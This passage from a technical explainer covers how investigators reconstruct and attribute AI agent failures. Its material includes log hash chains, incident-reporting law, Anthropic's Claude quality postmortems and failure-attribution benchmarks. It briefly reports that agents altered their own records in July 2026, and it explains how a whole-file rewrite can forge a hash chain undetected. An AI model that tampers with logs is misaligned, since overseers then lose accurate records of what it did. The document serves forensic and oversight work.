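Gruber and Hilgert could not fully reconstruct the model's input at a given moment, even with every file intact. OpenClaw sometimes stores a list of the files it added to the input, but the list may be missing or describe only the latest state. Investigators can recover older versions of a memory file from the agent's recorded edits, but not changes a user made directly in a text editor. The transcript does mark each compaction. In Yue's case, a mark shortly before the first deletion would support her explanation, but would not prove that compaction had removed the instruction to wait.

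Like Codex, OpenClaw receives only a reasoning summary and an encrypted block from the providers of several leading models. The researchers found Gemini 2.5 Flash's summaries informative but warned that such summaries can be incomplete.

Repeating an action did not always produce the same files. A request for a reminder sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes changed a file of periodic instructions called `HEARTBEAT.md`. An investigator who finds no scheduled task therefore cannot conclude that nobody asked for a reminder. But configuration files and folder layouts stayed the same across runs, so finding them missing or changed is better evidence that something unusual happened.

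The study covered one operating system and one version of a program that was changing quickly. It did not test how long the evidence lasts in normal use, so an investigator who arrives weeks later may find less than the researchers found minutes after each action.

### Hashes, clocks and outside records

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. With a modern function such as SHA-256, changing one character gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same code. If investigators hash a transcript when they copy it and get the same code a year later, they can be confident that the copy has not changed. They cannot tell from the match whether anyone changed the transcript before the first hash. If someone edited it on Thursday evening and investigators first hashed it on Friday, later hashes of the edited version will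 still match.

A hash chain protects a log while the system is still writing it. The harness computes each entry's code from the entry and the previous code:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)

Here eₙ is the nth entry, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of text. Altering entry 500 in a log of 1,000 changes its code and every later one, so anyone who recomputes the chain will find a mismatch. But someone who can rewrite the whole file can also replace those 501 codes, and the forged chain will pass the same check. Deleting the most recent entries leaves a shorter chain that is also valid.

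The usual defence is to send the latest code at intervals to a place that neither the agent nor its operators can alter. Suppose the harness does this every hour on the hour, and the forged payment takes place at 14:20. Someone could rewrite the payment's entry undetected until 15:00, but not afterwards. The chain also can't show that the entries were true or complete. If the harness recorded the wrong account number, for example, the chain would preserve that error.

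Investigators who combine logs from several machines need to align their clocks. They can estimate the difference from an exchange that both machines recorded. If the harness sends a request at t₁ and receives the answer at t₃, and the other machine stamps the request t₂, then that machine's clock is ahead by about

t₂ − (t₁ + t₃)/2

with a possible error of half the round trip, (t₃ − t₁)/2. Say the harness sends the payment request to the finance server at 14:20:05.0 and gets a reply at 14:20:05.8, while the server stamps the request 14:22:17.4. The server's clock is 2 minutes 12 seconds ahead, give or take 0.4 seconds. If the server also recorded a change to the supplier register at 14:21:30, the change seems to come after the payment. On the harness's clock it took place at 14:19:18, before the payment, and could have influenced it. Clocks drift, so investigators should repeat the calculation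 for several exchanges and note the correction separately, leaving the original timestamps alone.

The best way to check a record is to compare it with a second record that the agent could not write to. Gruber and Hilgert built a tool that compares OpenClaw's runtime log with its transcripts, since a tool call that appears only in the log may mean that someone edited the transcript. The comparison is possible only until the log expires. Both files are also stored on a machine where the agent may be able to run commands, so an agent with enough permissions could alter both. Agents did alter records in July 2026.

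Records held elsewhere are harder to falsify. The bank has its own list of transfers, and the email host may have the forged invoice as it arrived. The investigator can also compare the model provider's bill with the token counts that OpenClaw stores for each response. If the provider charged for 104 calls and the transcripts contain 101, the investigator should look for three missing calls. Requests that the harness repeated after a network fault could also explain the difference, so a mismatch alone does not prove tampering.

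### Legal duties in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act places its main logging duties on high-risk systems, which include many used in employment, education and border control. *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum log contents, such as the times of each use and the input that led to a match, only for remote biometric identification. It doesn't mention the inputs to a language model, so a company could argue that a log without them complies.

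Providers, the companies that develop such systems or put their name on them, must keep the logs under their control for at least six months (RGPD, *Article 19*). The same minimum applies to deployers, the organisations that use the systems (European Commission, *Article 26*). A deployer whose model runs on someone else's servers may therefore have no legal duty to keep the records an investigator most needs.

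None of these three articles applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

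The EU did not postpone Article 73, on reporting serious incidents, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the EU did postpone the rules that define "high-risk", so providers probably can't be required to report incidents under it before December 2027.

The European Commission's *Article 73* is still the clearest legal statement on preserving an AI system as evidence. It requires a provider to report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a "reasonable likelihood" of one. After a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link. These thresholds are lower than the one the ATSB uses for a finding, which makes sense for a report that starts an investigation. The provider may send an incomplete report first, but must then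 investigate and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

The provider must inform the authorities but doesn't have to wait for their permission. The wording covers alterations made during an investigation, but it is unclear whether this includes emergency repairs. A repair can also destroy evidence, so the safest course is to save a complete copy first, inform the authorities, and experiment only on duplicates.

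The 2026 regulation also made the European Commission's AI Office the supervisor of many systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider. The office can order these providers to retain data it needs to check compliance with the Act, but an order can help only if it arrives before the records are deleted.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents without undue delay, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. Developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, which details these duties, agree under Commitment 9 to report the chain of events and a root cause analysis, including the inputs involved and any safeguards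 that failed. They also agree to keep their incident documentation for at least five years. They can report using a form the Commission issued in November 2025, described in Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Applies, but perhaps to nobody yet |
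| EU code, Commitment 9 | Signatories with the most capable models | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary way to meet a binding duty |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
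| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

The two American laws are mainly about notification. SB 53 covers a narrow set of "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The report needs little more than the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies, and the law does not require developers to preserve the logs behind it. When Governor Kathy Hochul announced the signing of New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, the 72-hour reporting deadline was to run from when a developer determines that an incident has occurred. If the developer takes a long time to decide, its records could expire in the meantime.

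The invoice company probably has none of these duties, because paying suppliers is not a high-risk use and the company did not develop the model. But its insurer may demand more. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim involving AI. Several of the paper's contributors work for insurers, which would benefit from such reports. If the insurer required one, the company would need to show what its agent did, and that nobody changed the transcript afterwards, to recover its 40,000 euros.

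## Separate model faults from faults in the software around the model

The forged payment is a single event, but many AI failures first appear as a decline, when daily users complain that a system has become careless or forgetful. They usually blame the model, but its weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same until the developer installs a new version, while engineers may change the harness and the servers several times a week. An investigator has to find which change caused the decline, and often several happened at about the same time.

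### Find the change responsible

The investigator can start with a timeline of every change, showing when it began and ended and which users it reached. The timeline should include new models and changes to the system prompt, default settings, server software and request routing, as well as changes on the users' side, such as harder tasks. The investigator can safely rule out any change that came after the decline began as what started it. The timeline is less reliable for identifying the cause, because in a busy company several changes will precede almost any complaint.

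Investigators can narrow down the possible causes by splitting the traffic by model version, harness version, route and hardware. A fault in the weights should lower quality wherever that model runs, while a fault in the software for one type of chip should lower the quality of only the requests that ran on that chip.

The split may also reveal a group that the suspected change could not have reached, such as customers who use the same model through another company's servers. Suppose the success rate falls by 6 percentage points among users who received the change and by 2 points among those who did not. The change then probably accounts for about 4 points of the drop, provided the two groups' success rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

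Engineers can then reverse one change at a time and rerun the same tasks enough times to account for nondeterminism. In an emergency, they may reasonably reverse every change at once. If the system recovers, they won't know which change mattered, but they can test the changes separately on a copy of the system afterwards.

Suppose the invoice company installs a new model and a new harness in the same week, and the agent starts misreading more amounts. Staff can run the same 1,000 saved invoices through every combination of old and new:

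| Model | Harness | Misread if the model is at fault | Misread if the harness is at fault | Misread if only the combination fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| New | Old | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Old | New | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| New | New | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The last column is a real possibility, because engineers tune a harness to a particular model.

### September 2025: three faults in the servers

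In August 2025, users began reporting worse answers from Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the decline to three bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models.

| Fault | What went wrong | When | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a longer context window | From 5 August, with a fix from 4 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour on 31 August |
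| Output corruption | A wrong setting made out-of-place tokens likely, such as Thai characters in an English answer | 25 August to 2 September | Not published |
| Compiler bug | The software that selects tokens sometimes discarded the most probable one | From 25 or 26 August, reversed on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 | Not published |

The routing error was the hardest to connect to a change. Complaints jumped on 29 August, when a routine adjustment to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers sent more requests to the wrong ones. Engineers missed the connection at first because the adjustment looked harmless. Anthropic credits users' detailed reports with helping to isolate the faults, but does not describe the test that exposed this one. It does report that misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock platform and stayed below 0.0004%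 on Google's Vertex AI, which makes customers on those platforms a good comparison group. If Sonnet 4 itself had deteriorated, they should have noticed too.

The output corruption was easier to recognise because Thai characters in an English answer suggest a fault in token selection. It affected only Anthropic's own service on TPUs, Google's AI chips. Engineers found the incorrect setting and reversed it.

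The clearest evidence for the compiler bug came from a small program engineers wrote, which reproduced the error on TPUs but gave correct results on ordinary processors. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular chip. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5, but for Opus 3 it had only user reports consistent with the bug. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution.

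The compiler bug also had a longer history than the timeline suggested. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token occasionally disappeared at temperature 0, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they traced that problem to calculations done at different levels of numerical precision, which gave different results for which token ranked highest. They corrected this and removed the workaround, not knowing that the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a faster, approximate method of finding the top tokens. Reversing the August change could stop the errors, but the approximate method would still be faulty. A successful reversal therefore shows what triggered a failure, which may not be the underlying defect.

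This bug also appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. An engineer who turned on extra logging to catch it might have stopped it from occurring.

### How a small fault disappears in an average

Anthropic admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that they missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations. Even without these problems, an average score would have been a poor way to detect the decline.

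If a fault affects a share f of requests and lowers their success rate by d, the overall success rate falls by f × d. Suppose a model normally solves 80% of a set of tasks but only 30% when the fault occurs, so d is 50 percentage points. If the fault affects 0.8% of requests, the overall success rate falls by 0.4 points, from 80% to 79.6%.

A common rule of thumb gives the number of tasks needed to detect such a drop:

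n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ δ²

p is the normal success rate, δ is the drop in the average, and n is the number of tasks to run on each of the two versions. Running n tasks on each gives an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size and a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed.

| Share of requests affected | Drop in the average | Tasks needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 16%, the worst hour | 8 points | 400 |
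| 0.8%, early August | 0.4 points | 160,000 |
| 0.18%, the peak on Bedrock | 0.09 points | 3.2 million |

Because δ is squared, a fault that affects a twentieth as many requests takes 400 times as many tasks to detect. If the model repairs most of the damage, so that d is 5 points instead of 50, the number of tasks needed to detect the 0.8% fault would rise to 16 million.

Splitting the traffic avoids this dilution. If an investigator compares requests on the faulty route with the others, the drop is from 80% to 30%, and about 15 tasks from each group would be enough to detect it. Choosing which split to try is difficult, because someone who compares a hundred groups will find some differences by chance.

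A recognisable symptom also helps. If a fault affects a fraction f of requests, an investigator needs to examine about 3 ÷ f requests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one affected request, or roughly 375 if the fault affects 0.8%. One affected request can reveal a fault that inserts stray Thai characters, but not one that makes code slightly worse. After the incident, Anthropic added checks for unexpected characters.

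These calculations assume that each request has an independent chance of reaching the faulty servers. Requests weren't independent in August 2025, because follow-up messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the first. This "sticky" routing explains why some users had repeated problems while others noticed nothing. It also means that 1,000 test requests in a single conversation might test only one server. If an evaluation runs on separate test servers with no routing error, f is zero and no sample is large enough to detect the fault. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its customers.

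### April 2026: three changes to the harness

In early 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that its quality had declined again. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, identifies three changes, this time mainly in the harness.

| Change | Active | Purpose | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | The model reasoned less before acting |
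| Old reasoning cleared when a user returned to a session after an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Faster, cheaper restarts | A bug repeated the clearing on every later turn, so the model lost its reasons for earlier steps |
| System prompt limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless a task needed more | 16 to 20 April | Less wordy output | Worse code |

The first two changes overlapped from 26 March to 7 April. None of the three was active between 10 and 16 April, at least for users who had installed the latest version. Complaints should therefore have fallen that week and risen again afterward, but Anthropic published no daily counts that would show whether they did.

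Anthropic's best evidence that the models were sound is that its API, the service through which other software calls the same models, was unaffected. The company says it confirmed this immediately, though it published no measurements from the API. Willison also concluded that the fault was in the harness.

Anthropic's staff use Claude Code every day, but many used a different build from the public one. The bug that cleared the model's reasoning appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so an evaluation that starts every task in a new session would never trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find. One concerned how the servers queued messages and ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and accidentally suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested public builds. The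 engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

Engineers found the problem with the word limits by ablation, removing one line of the system prompt at a time and measuring the effect. Weeks of testing before the release had shown no decline, but when they used a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. If that means 3 percentage points, the rule of thumb above gives about 2,800 tasks per version at a normal success rate of 80%. Anthropic doesn't report the number of tasks or evaluations. If it ran twenty evaluations, one false alarm would be unsurprising, although a drop in both models makes chance less likely. The result was ample reason to remove the line, since doing so was easy, but it doesn't show how many complaints the line caused, and the line can't have caused any before 16 April.

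Investigators also need to check that a reversal has taken effect. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that a Reddit user still found the word limits in the system prompt after Anthropic announced their removal. The user wrote a script to counteract five bad habits and got better results, which InfoQ treats as confirming Anthropic's diagnosis. But the script targeted all five at once, so the improvement can't be attributed to any one of them.

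### The outside audit

Before Anthropic published its explanation, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, complained on GitHub that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering" (quoted in PC Gamer, *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*). The complaint came with an audit of 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from 30 January to 1 April. Her collaborator Ben Vanik supplied the data analysis and also posted the text as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026).

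The main finding is that the agent had stopped reading code before changing it. The number of files it read per edit fell from 6.6 in the first two weeks to 2.0 after 8 March. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6% to 34%. The audit attributes this to a reduction in the model's reasoning, and states that the decline "correlates precisely" with Anthropic's decision to hide reasoning text from users. Setting the audit's weekly figures beside the known changes gives a different picture:

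| Week beginning | Files read per edit | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | 21.8 | |
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | Adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to reason on each turn, arrives with Opus 4.6 |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Default effort lowered (4 March), hiding of reasoning begins (5 March) |
| 9 March | 2.2 | Reasoning fully hidden (12 March) |
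| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | Bug that clears reasoning begins (26 March) |
| 30 March | 1.6 | |

In the table, most of the fall came before Anthropic hid any reasoning, so hiding it cannot have started the decline. Of the three causes Anthropic gives, the lower default effort also came after most of the fall, the bug that cleared reasoning affected only the last week of data, and the word limits came two weeks after the data ended. InfoQ writes that the symptoms "align closely" with these causes, but the dates support that only for the later, smaller part of the decline.

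Adaptive thinking fits the February dates better. The blog post *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) dates it to 9 February and traces the replies of Claude Code's creator, Boris Cherny. Cherny first answered that hiding the reasoning changed only the display, and closed the complaint. Later the same day, writing as bcherny on Hacker News, he described five transcripts from another user, all of whose requests had used high effort. The turns on which the model invented facts contained no reasoning, while those with deep reasoning were correct. He suspected that adaptive thinking was assigning too little reasoning to some turns. Two users then tried a setting that turns it off. One reported a huge improvement, and the other reported similarly poor results. Anthropic's April report does not list adaptive thinking among the causes.

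A new model also arrived in February, so the early decline could be a model fault, a harness fault or neither. The users' work was also changing. The audit's percentages imply about 1,200 tool calls a day in the first two weeks and 4,700 a day in the next three. An agent may read less per edit because its tasks have changed. To separate these explanations, someone would have to run the old and new models on the same tasks, with adaptive thinking on and off.

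Some of the audit's other evidence is weaker than it looks. A script that caught phrases such as "should I continue?" fired 173 times after 8 March and never before, but each phrase had been taken from an incident in which the agent tried to stop early. The audit also suggests that Anthropic rationed reasoning when its servers were busy, because estimated reasoning varied 8.8-fold between hours of the day after 8 March, compared with 2.6-fold before. Without two early-morning hours that had only 13 and 50 observations, the variation after 8 March is also 2.6-fold.

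Laurenzo was right that the agent's behaviour had changed, and Anthropic later confirmed that quality had fallen for some users in March. She was wrong to connect the decline so closely to hidden reasoning, but the audit was partly right about the mechanism, since two of Anthropic's three changes reduced the reasoning available to the model. Her mistake was to treat matching dates as proof when several other things had changed in the same weeks. An investigator should also test a suspected cause with a prediction that could turn out false. If hiding the reasoning had caused the decline, the agent should have kept reading files normally until 5 March, but the audit's own table shows that it did not.

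### Using AI to diagnose an outage

Claude wrote the text of the audit from the users' logs and was overconfident about causes. Palcuie, an Anthropic engineer, has seen similar behavior during outages. In the 2026 conference talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie calls Claude superhuman at collecting evidence but unreliable at working out what the evidence means.

On New Year's Eve, for example, Palcuie asked Claude about a rise in server errors. Claude found a crash in the code that processes images, then noticed that the failing requests each contained exactly 22 images and came from about 200 accounts. It then found about 4,000 accounts created in the same way, most of them still unused. Claude concluded that this was fraud, whereas Palcuie would have reported an ordinary bug.

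The failures in interpretation often involve a cache of intermediate results for text the servers have already processed. When the servers lose this cache, they have to process whole conversations again, so a graph shows processing requests doubling just as errors appear. Claude regularly concludes that demand has risen and recommends more servers, when the cache needs repair. Palcuie has corrected it six or seven times. Adding the correction to Claude's instructions helps with this situation but not with the many others in which two lines on a graph rise together. An investigator could check whether demand rose by counting users' messages before they reach the cache, though users who retry after an error will raise that count too.

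Claude is more dependable when it can search a timeline of changes. Palcuie's colleagues keep a list of major changes across the company, and Claude can quickly pick out those made shortly before an incident. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes how Claude traced the failure of about 44 automated tests to run to a setting that someone had switched on that morning. Palcuie treats such matches as possible causes. If a change is easy to reverse, engineers reverse it and see whether the errors stop.

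These are one engineer's impressions of early 2026 models, without a measured error rate, and newer models may do better. When Anthropic later gave Opus 4.7 the code changes that had introduced the reasoning-clearing bug, along with the related code, the model found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. However, the engineers already knew which changes were faulty, and finding the bug in those is easier than picking them out of hundreds of harmless ones.

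Palcuie also has Claude draft post-incident reports. It compiles the sequence of events well, but it tends to settle on a single root cause and can't explain, for instance, why a team never tested its backup database. So he tells it to mark a gap wherever it is unsure, and the team considers a report finished only when a person has resolved every gap.

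## Test which step made an agent fail

Once investigators know which software was running, they usually look for the decisive step in the failed run, which is the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. They can identify it by reading the transcript, or they can restore the system to its state just before a suspected step, change one thing and let it continue. Replaying the run takes longer, but it can show what a correction would have done, which a reader can only estimate.

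### What a benchmark label means

Researchers measure how well people or models find the decisive step by using benchmarks, collections of failed runs for which somebody has already recorded an answer. Much of this work uses Who&When (2025), the collection mentioned earlier that lacks the agents' inputs. Its failures come from systems in which several agents work together, and annotators named the responsible agent and the decisive step in each. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, express the definition behind these labels as an experiment. Replace the action at step t with a feasible better one, keep everything before it, and let the system continue. If the new run succeeds, step t is a decisive error, and the label goes to the earliest one:

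t* = min { t : correcting step t makes the run succeed }

The labels still rest on people's judgement of what a correction would have done. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object that researchers define the cause by an experiment but identify it by reading instead of running that experiment.

The definition also fits the invoice case badly. It leaves open what counts as a feasible correction. Asking the employee at step 2 what "clear" meant might also have saved the money, and step 2 comes long before the payment at step 6. Jin and colleagues also count only the model's own actions as candidates, so a method built on their definition could never identify step 4, where the harness removed the payment rule. A run may also contain several errors. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*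 (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that 81% of 143 runs in another collection, TRAIL, have more than one marked error, with an average of about four.

*Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids the annotators' guesswork by adding errors to successful runs. Its pipeline replays the beginning of a run exactly, inserts one error and lets the run continue to failure. The label is certain because the researchers put the error there. The dataset contains 12,326 failed runs from 26 benchmarks. *AgenTracer* had already used replay and deliberate faults to label failures, but according to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, it regenerated the whole run, so the part before the fault could differ from the original.

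### How well models read transcripts

The figures below are the share of runs in which each method named the labelled step. The random-guess figures and the results for GPT-5.6 Luna and ReCast come from Jin and colleagues. The Qwen3.8-Max results come from *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which used a different part of Who&When Pro, made up of multi-agent runs.

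| Method | Who&When, automatically generated systems | Who&When, hand-built systems | Who&When Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 16% | 6% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, judging one step at a time | 32% | 19% | 64% |
| Qwen3.8-Max, prompted | 11% | 12% | 72% |
| ReCast | 45% | 33% | 91% |

ReCast ranks the steps using a language model's internal activations instead of asking a model for its opinion. It records the activations as the model processes the run, and a small trained network uses them to produce the ranking. For the last column, Jin and colleagues trained the network on other runs from Who&When Pro, so its training data included many errors inserted by the same pipeline.

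The gap between the columns has other likely causes. Runs in Who&When Pro average only 7.5 steps, which is why random guessing does so well. An error inserted into a run that was going well may also be easier to spot than one that grew out of earlier misunderstandings. The Who&When columns are the better guide for someone investigating a real failure. Naagarajan and Streif report that the best published method finds the labelled step in only 52% of runs from Who&When's automatically generated systems.

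How a model reads the transcript also affects its accuracy. GPT-5.6 Luna found 64% of the steps in Who&When Pro when it judged them one at a time, but 33% when it received the whole transcript and answered once. Models also do better on coarser questions, such as what kind of fault was responsible. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, a model that could run code and tests investigated failures on a programming benchmark. Its agreement with people on the kind of fault was 0.83, compared with 0.93 between people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Weaker models tended to blame the task for the agent's mistakes.

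### The last-step shortcut

A method can also score high because the labels follow a simple pattern, such as the failing step usually being the last one. Naagarajan and Streif tested a rule that always picks the last step without reading the run. On three groups of failed runs by simulated airline and shop customer-service agents, the rule was correct 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. None of the methods they tested did as well on those groups. Their own method, which uses the agent's internal activations, scored 31%, 53% and 12%.

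This is because most of the agents stopped too early, often by handing the customer to a human, when they could still have finished the task. No step had made success impossible, so by convention the label went to the point where the agent gave up, which is by definition near the end. Naagarajan and Streif checked 596 failures by replay and found only 66 (11%) in which an action had made success impossible. On those 66, the last-step rule did little better than chance.

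This test is stricter than the definition in Who&When, under which giving up can be a decisive error if the agent would have succeeded by carrying on. Failures outside the 11% may therefore still have had a correctable step. But the figure does mean that a score on these runs mostly measures whether a method follows the labelling convention. When Naagarajan and Streif told one model that an early stop is labelled at the point where the agent gives up, its accuracy on one group rose from 41% to 85%, although the runs were the same.

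The range of 67% to 96% comes only from these three groups, in which early stops dominate. Canale and Soulis, whose replay experiment is described later in this section, cite it too broadly, as a result for existing benchmarks generally. On Who&When, the best rule based on position alone scores 12% on the hand-built systems and 16% on the others, so the shortcut explains little of the recent results there. It does undermine an older result, because the best step accuracy in the original study of the hand-built systems was about 9%, lower than the 12% from always naming the last step.

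Naagarajan and Streif therefore propose reporting the lift:

L = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best position rule

They choose the position rule on one half of the runs and score it on the other, so that the rule isn't fitted to the runs used to score it. Six of their 30 comparisons still showed a positive lift after correction for the number of tests, and all six concerned errors in mathematical solutions. None of the methods they ran on agents' transcripts passed, though several systems published by others do have a clear advantage.

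### Search for evidence against the first explanation

When a record is long, a model may also find a plausible cause early and leave the rest unread. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, propose treating the task as a search in which the investigator considers several explanations and rules them out as contrary evidence turns up. Their method lets a model reach a first diagnosis, then tells it three times to challenge that diagnosis with evidence it has not yet examined. In a control condition, the model is asked three times to reconsider its answer without being told to look further.

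The evaluation covered 50 failures with very long records, half of them over 286,000 tokens. It used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lower when causes are missed or wrongly named. Claude Opus 4.8 improved from 0.47 to 0.61 with the search instruction, but only to 0.48 in the control condition. GPT-5.5 improved from 0.36 to 0.57 in both, so the request to reconsider was enough for that model.

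Half the transcripts in Who&When are shorter than 2,400 tokens, so the model's first reading covered most of the evidence. Further requests to search mainly pressured the model to change its answer, and it often abandoned a correct one. An investigator should therefore ask the model to keep searching only while relevant material remains unread.

In the invoice case, a model that stops searching at the planted line (suspect A) has a convincing explanation by step 5. If it kept searching, it would also find that the payment rule was missing from the input to step 6 (suspect B). But reading alone cannot show which of the two faults mattered.

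Counting many transcripts doesn't solve the problem either. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined 9,199 successful attacks on agents and found that 85% had arrived through responses from online services. But 85% of the labelled tasks in the collection delivered their attack by that route, so the figure reflects how the researchers built the collection and doesn't show a particular weakness in how agents treat such responses.

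### Replace one action and run the agent again

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, score a diagnosis by acting on it. They built a simulated back office for an online shop, in which agents refund late deliveries, handle product recalls and record damaged stock. A program checks the final state exactly, for example whether each refund is right to the cent. When an agent fails, the procedure is as follows:

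1. A second model, the diagnoser, reads the whole run, which has 66 steps on average. It knows that the run failed but not why.
2. The diagnoser names one step and one replacement action. It cannot pass advice to the agent, because the software discards or shortens any free text in the action.
3. The software restores the state before that step by repeating every earlier action from the beginning. It checks that each result matches the recorded one byte for byte.
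4. The software carries out the replacement, and the original agent continues alone until it finishes. This happens five times.
5. The software restores the same state five more times and carries out the agent's original action instead. Canale and Soulis call this the placebo.

The score, which they call causal repair, is the difference between the two success rates:

ρ = (1/5) Σ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/5) Σ Yⱼ(t, aₜ)

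Here t is the chosen step, aₜ is the agent's original action, a′ is the replacement action, and Yⱼ is 1 if the jth continuation succeeds and 0 if it fails. Each sum runs over five continuations.

The placebo matters because agents sometimes recover without help when given another try. Canale and Soulis restored the failed runs at random steps and repeated the original action, and 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. If they had not subtracted this placebo rate, a diagnosis that changed nothing could have scored almost 28 points.

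One failed run shows how the scores work. An agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and the checking program rejected the result because the email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Diagnosers proposed different repairs:

| Diagnoser | Replacement | Successes with the replacement | Successes with the placebo | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 and six others | Step 43: send a different email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
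| Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Haiku 5.5 | Step 34: look up an order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Step 42: refund a different amount | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

The changed refund at step 42 made success less likely. Results from five continuations are noisy, though. In the placebo column, the same agent repeating its own actions succeeded three times from step 42 and once from step 43.

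#### What the scores show

Canale and Soulis used only failures that recurred, which left 62. The agent had to fail at least two of three fresh attempts at the task and succeed in at most one of five unchanged replays from its first irreversible action. An agent that pays the forged invoice in three fresh runs out of ten would probably not have qualified, so the results provide little evidence about occasional failures.

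Grok 4.7 had the highest score of the 13 models, at +51.3 points (95% confidence interval +40 to +63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, at +32.3. None of the differences between the 78 pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The models also ran at different levels of reasoning effort, and Haiku 5.5 rose to +47.4 at its highest effort. Canale and Soulis calculate that they would need about 84 failures to distinguish reliably between two models ten points apart. The experiment therefore supports the claim that current models can repair about half of such failures with one action, but it doesn't support a ranking of the models.

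The shortcut of always choosing a run's final step did not work under this scoring. When Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to use it, the model's score fell from +45.2 to +28.1.

Individual diagnoses were less stable than the averages. GPT-6 Luna diagnosed all 62 failures twice and chose the same step both times in only 74% of them. An investigator who uses a model this way should collect several diagnoses and test each one, even when models agree. GPT-6 Astra chose the step that the other models chose most often more frequently than any other model did, but it ranked eighth in repairing the failures.

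### Why a repair need not be the cause

Canale and Soulis state that causal repair does not measure the root cause. Suppose an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy at step 5 would repair the run, and so would making it issue the right refund at step 40. Both replacements score well, though only the first corrects the original mistake.

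Some repairs worked even though the diagnoser could not see the crucial evidence. In 33 of the 62 failures, part of the information was in images such as photographed forms, and in 17 of these the agent had never opened an image. Two diagnosers that could read only text still scored about +42 and +39 on these tasks, probably because telling the agent to open the image was often enough.

For the forged invoice, a diagnoser would probably replace the payment at step 6 with a message asking the employee to confirm the account. That change would prevent the loss whichever suspected cause was the real one, as would requiring a second signature.

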